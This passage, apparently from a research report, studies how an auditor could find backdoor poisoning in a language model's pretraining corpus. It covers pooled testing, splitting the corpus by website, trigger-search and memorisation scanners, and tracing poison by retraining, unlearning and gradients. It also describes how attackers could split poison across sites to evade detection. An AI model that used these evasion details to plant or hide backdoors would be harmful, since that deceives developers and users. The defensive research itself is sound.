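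Even with a sharp threshold, pooled testing would require far too many training runs. Suppose a model learns the backdoor from 200 poisoned documents but never from 199, and the corpus contains 2,500 of them. The best pools then each contain about 8% of the corpus. By the counting bound, the auditor needs at least 58,000 tests, which together process as much text as 4,700 passes through the corpus. Even with the smallest probe model, that would take 28 times as much computation as the full training run.

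Tran and colleagues also study tests in which the tester can choose the threshold each time. A developer might be able to adjust the threshold by changing the size of the probe model or the number of times it trains on each document. Choosing the threshold can simplify the design, but Tran and colleagues prove that the counting bound still applies. Finding individual documents by training would therefore still be too expensive.

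### Repeating the documents in a pool

Repetition is one way to lower the threshold. Van der Hofstad and colleagues point out that if each item can enter a pool several times, including every item t times turns a test with threshold t into an ordinary one. For the reference corpus, a model could be trained twice on half the documents. A half with 125 poisoned documents would then give the model 250 exposures to poison, and the test would take as much compute as one pass through the whole corpus.

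This works only if the model learns as much from a repeated document as from a new one. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate updates on poisoned data is what counts. If they are right, repetition should help as long as the copies are in different batches.

Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that a few repetitions are useful. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models, each with one to six passes through the data. Subtle behaviours, such as speaking badly of one person, needed more passes than simple ones.

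Hundreds of repetitions are less likely to work. In the 2025 experiments, each poisoned document had a different opening and different gibberish, and only the trigger stayed the same. A model trained on 250 of these documents has to associate gibberish with the trigger, but a model trained on one document 250 times can memorise it without learning what the trigger does. It would also be trained on every clean document 250 times and memorise many of those.

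An auditor can check whether repeated documents work as well as different ones by planting a harmless backdoor with a known trigger. For example, the auditor could train one model on 250 different planted documents and another on 125 documents repeated twice, then compare how well the trigger works in each. With a 600M-parameter model and 12 billion tokens, each run would cost about $60. The auditor could use the same kind of backdoor to measure the sensitivity of any larger test, although another backdoor might have a different threshold.

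van der Hofstad and colleagues also describe a method without repetition, which adds t − 1 known defective items to every pool. A single unknown one is then enough to reach the threshold. This is of little use here, because an auditor with 249 documents from the same attack could probably work out the trigger by reading them.

### Splitting the corpus by source

Training works much better as a test if the poisoned documents are all on one website. The auditor can then split the corpus by website instead of at random, which keeps all 250 poisoned documents in one half, and continue the search in the half that tests positive.

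If the corpus comes from 10 million websites, 24 splits are enough to find the poisoned one. The auditor first tests the whole corpus, then one half of what remains at each split, so training on all the pools takes about two passes through the corpus. With a 600M model, this costs roughly $100,000, or 1.2% of the cost of the full training run.

After about ten splits, the pool is too small to train a competent model, but the auditor can add documents from the halves that tested negative. Each of these later tests needs only about 12 billion tokens, and the conditions are close to those in which Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents are enough to poison a model.

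An attacker can make this harder by putting 125 poisoned documents on each of two websites. If a split separates the sites, each half contains only 125 poisoned documents and falls into the gap. The auditor can get around this by dividing the pool into quarters and testing all six pairs of quarters, at least one of which contains both websites and all 250 documents. Repeating this at each stage takes up to about seven passes through the corpus, which is 4% of the full run.

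This approach quickly becomes impractical as the number of websites grows. With 25 poisoned documents on each of ten websites, the auditor would cut the pool into 20 parts and might have to test all 184,756 ways of choosing ten of them. But if the attacker puts 250 on each site, every site can produce a positive test by itself, so ordinary pooled testing applies, with websites as the items. The counting bound gives about 214 tests, each on 7% of the corpus. Together they amount to 15 passes over the corpus, or 9% of the full run.

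The auditor could also split the corpus by type of text or by date instead of by website. If an attacker comments on thousands of unrelated pages, collecting the comments from every page would put all the poison in one pool. If the attacker posts everything within a few weeks, splitting the corpus by the date when text first appeared would also keep the poisoned documents together. Each of these tests requires the auditor to guess where or when the attacker posted, but not what the poison looks like.

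### Looking for an unknown trigger

All of these searches assume that the auditor can tell whether a probe model has a backdoor, which is hard without knowing the trigger.

A poisoned model's ordinary output shows little sign of the poisoning. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models issued the malicious command in 0.0% of their answers to ordinary command-line requests. The rate was at most 0.06% when the researchers used the prompts from their punctuation tests without the trigger. At a rate of 0.06%, an auditor would need about 5,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, and most of the models probably produced it less often.

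Auditors also can't try every possible trigger, so they need a way to narrow the search. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of possible three-token triggers at more than 3 quadrillion for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

Some methods use gradients to change a string step by step until it triggers the unwanted behaviour. Hughes and colleagues tested three of these methods on their backdoored models, which range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. None recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that also make models without a backdoor misbehave.

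A simple look-up did better. The researchers mixed the real trigger in with about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the model did what the attacker wanted. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

This tests whether a trigger can be recognised, but an auditor also has to find one. The researchers made sure the real trigger was on the list, inserted it where the model had seen it in training, and assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. The result is therefore an optimistic estimate of what an auditor could do with random tokens.

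Even then, some models produced too many false alarms. One version of Qwen3-4B was supposed to label harmful prompts as unsafe, but 97% of random candidates changed the label. In another backdoored version, the real trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring how strongly the input affects the parameters that control the behaviour. Real triggers usually weakened this effect, while most jailbreaks did not. They also suggest treating a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself.

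Li and colleagues address a related problem in language models that sort text into categories. They poisoned a small model so that it classified film reviews containing the phrase "Tell me seriously" as positive. When they ranked single words by their effect on the model's answer, words of praise ranked highest and "seriously" was 830th. They then penalised words that changed the model's internal state the way an ordinary positive review does, which moved "seriously" up to second.

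The penalty is useful because it does not require a list of words to exclude, but it depends on a fixed set of answers and examples of each, such as positive and negative reviews. A probe model trained on web text has no such set, so the auditor would have to choose a task that the attacker might have targeted.

### Getting the model to reveal its poison

Another approach uses what the model has memorised from its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often output text from their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

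The scanner collects phrases that recur in this output and tests them as candidate triggers. It looks for three signs that a trigger is active:

- The model pays little attention to the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt.
- Its next words become more predictable.
- Its answer differs sharply from the one it gives without the candidate.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. It did not always need to find the exact trigger, since in one small model a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

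These are the best results here for an auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, but all the backdoors came from fine-tuning. Poison makes up a substantial part of a fine-tuning dataset and is among the last things the model learns. In the reference case, only one document in 40 million is poisoned, and the model may not repeat the poison in 510 attempts. The researchers also tested mainly fixed triggers, so the results provide little evidence about triggers based on a topic.

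Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried this kind of extraction on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorised poison. They propose a method that does not depend on memorisation. The auditor fine-tunes a second model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the second model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

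The researchers ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this difference. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91 for eight backdoored models, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. Prompts related to the trigger can also stand out, though much less, so the auditor might notice a suspicious topic without guessing the trigger itself. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the real trigger differed from normal by 204 standard deviations and similar prompts by 3.7.

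This method could suit an auditor who has split the corpus by source. The probe model trained on one half could serve as the second model when testing the other half, and only one of them would have the backdoor. But the two halves would also teach the models different facts, and nobody has shown that the method can tell those differences from a backdoor. It may also miss a backdoor triggered by a meaningless string, because no ordinary prompt is close to that string.

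A coarse search may be enough when the trigger is a topic. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to react to phrases about Joe Biden and found that phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. An auditor might therefore find such a backdoor by testing the model on a few thousand broad subjects. If the behaviour is only a negative opinion of one person, the auditor would still have to notice it among the many opinions that models pick up from ordinary text.

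### Many candidate triggers in one prompt

An auditor with access to the corpus has far fewer candidate triggers to check than someone who has only the model. A trigger string that appears in 250 poisoned documents must be in the table of string counts. By the estimate in the previous section, about 600 million strings occur between 200 and 300 times, compared with quadrillions of possible triggers.

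If the backdoor activates reliably, the auditor can test each string separately. With a 50-token prompt, a five-token string and a 50-token answer, testing all 600 million strings on a 4B probe model takes about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. That would cost about $700 at the rates above, and somewhat more in practice because GPUs are less efficient at generating text than at training.

Unreliable backdoors cost much more to detect. Hu and colleagues' punctuation trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. For a 95% chance of seeing a backdoor like this, an auditor would have to try the trigger 32 times on each of 27 prompts, generating 864 answers. Doing this for every candidate would cost about $300,000, nearly as much as training the probe model.

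Here the auditor can pool candidates by putting 100 strings into the same prompt. If the model misbehaves, the auditor tests half of them and keeps halving, which takes about seven rounds to find the trigger. Because the model gives one answer per 100 candidates, the cost of the initial search falls from $300,000 to about $4,000. This meets the first condition for pooling, that testing many items together costs about as much as testing one.

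The second condition is that the trigger must still work when surrounded by 99 other strings. The evidence that it does is indirect but encouraging. Hu and colleagues inserted their punctuation trigger at random positions and got a success rate of 12.5%, close to the 10.5% they got when it was inside a block of related text. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that a trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a backdoored model processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt.

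But a list of 100 odd strings is an unusual prompt and may itself cause strange answers. The experiments with ToxScreen show how often random strings can change a model's behaviour. The auditor should therefore give the same lists to a control model and plant a known trigger in some lists to see how often it still works.

Like the string counts it starts from, the approach is limited to triggers that appear in the corpus as uncommon strings.

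### Tracing a bad output by retraining

Sometimes the auditor already has an example of the backdoor at work, perhaps from a user report, and needs to find the documents that caused it. If a text search finds nothing, the auditor can look for documents whose removal from the training data makes the behaviour disappear.

In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train many models on random subsets of the data and record how strongly each model shows the behaviour. They then use LASSO, a form of regression that assumes most examples contribute nothing, to estimate how much each training example contributes on average. They call this contribution the average marginal effect, or AME.

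The method has to use subsets of many sizes because poisoned examples can substitute for one another. In a test with small photographs, removing half of the data at random did not change a poisoned prediction. The prediction changed only when the subset contained about 10% to 50% of the data. If a corpus has 2,500 poisoned documents and it takes 100 to 250 of them to poison a model, the informative subsets contain 4% to 10% of the corpus.

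The number of models to train grows in proportion to k log N, where k is the number of examples that matter and N is the size of the dataset. For the reference case, 250 × ln(10 billion) is about 5,800, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the data. If the subsets average half the corpus, training 5,800 600M-parameter models would take 17 times as much computation as the full run. Threshold group testing faces the same obstacle, because in both cases the auditor is checking 10 billion separate documents.

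Lin and colleagues also let the user group examples by source and estimate each group's contribution. If one website out of 10 million is responsible, k log N falls to about 16. If the constant were 10, the auditor would need only 160 models, which together would take about half as much compute as the full run. The simple search by splitting takes less compute if all the poison is on one site, but the regression can also handle results that vary by chance.

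### Unlearning and gradients

Approximate unlearning avoids training a new model for each test by changing an existing model to behave roughly as if certain examples had not been in its training data. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes how a method called Poison Forensics uses this. The method groups training examples with similar gradients and makes the model unlearn one group at a time. If the bad output remains, the method treats that group as harmless and removes it from the list of suspects. It repeats this until it cannot rule out any more examples.

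This method can miss poison because a backdoor can survive the removal of some of its poisoned documents. Suppose an attacker puts 250 poisoned documents on each of two websites. Unlearning either site leaves the other's 250, so the bad output remains and the method may flag neither. Rose and colleagues show that unlearning can fail badly in an idealised setting when two contributors supply the same poison. They also found that approximate unlearning differs from real retraining by enough for an attacker to exploit.

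Rose and colleagues' own method compares gradients directly. It calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make the bad output more likely, then looks for training examples that push the weights in a similar direction. Unlike unlearning, this can identify both websites in the example above, because each poisoned document has its own score. The method then adds up the scores of each contributor's most relevant examples. Rose and colleagues tested it on ten attacks and four datasets of images, text and malware.

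A high score does not prove that a document is poisoned, because genuine installation guides would also make a command that downloads and runs a script more likely. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, address a similar problem in models that many participants train together. They calculate each participant's influence on the bad output and on an unrelated input with the same label. Honest participants with many examples of that label influence both, while attackers mainly influence the bad output. They report that Poison Forensics and an earlier gradient method did worse on data with unequal numbers of examples per label.

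An auditor of a text corpus could make the same comparison by measuring how strongly documents influence the malicious command with and without the trigger. Installation guides should influence it in both cases, while poisoned documents should influence it mainly when the trigger is present. But these studies used datasets far smaller than a pretraining corpus and models that choose from a fixed list of labels, so they do not show whether the method can pick out 250 documents among 10 billion.

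Calculating a gradient for every document also takes a lot of computation. It requires about as much as training on the corpus once, and some methods repeat it for several saved versions of the model. Rose and colleagues save storage by keeping only compressed gradients. If each compressed gradient contains 1,000 two-byte numbers, the gradients of 10 billion documents would take up 20 terabytes.

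The auditor can save a lot of computation by first searching the corpus for text related to the bad output and calculating gradients only for the results. For a million documents, this takes about 0.01% of the computation of the full training run. The auditor can then read the highest-scoring documents, look for a common source or phrase, and search the rest of the corpus for it. To check the result, the auditor can train two probe models, one with the suspected documents and one without, and see whether only the first has the backdoor.
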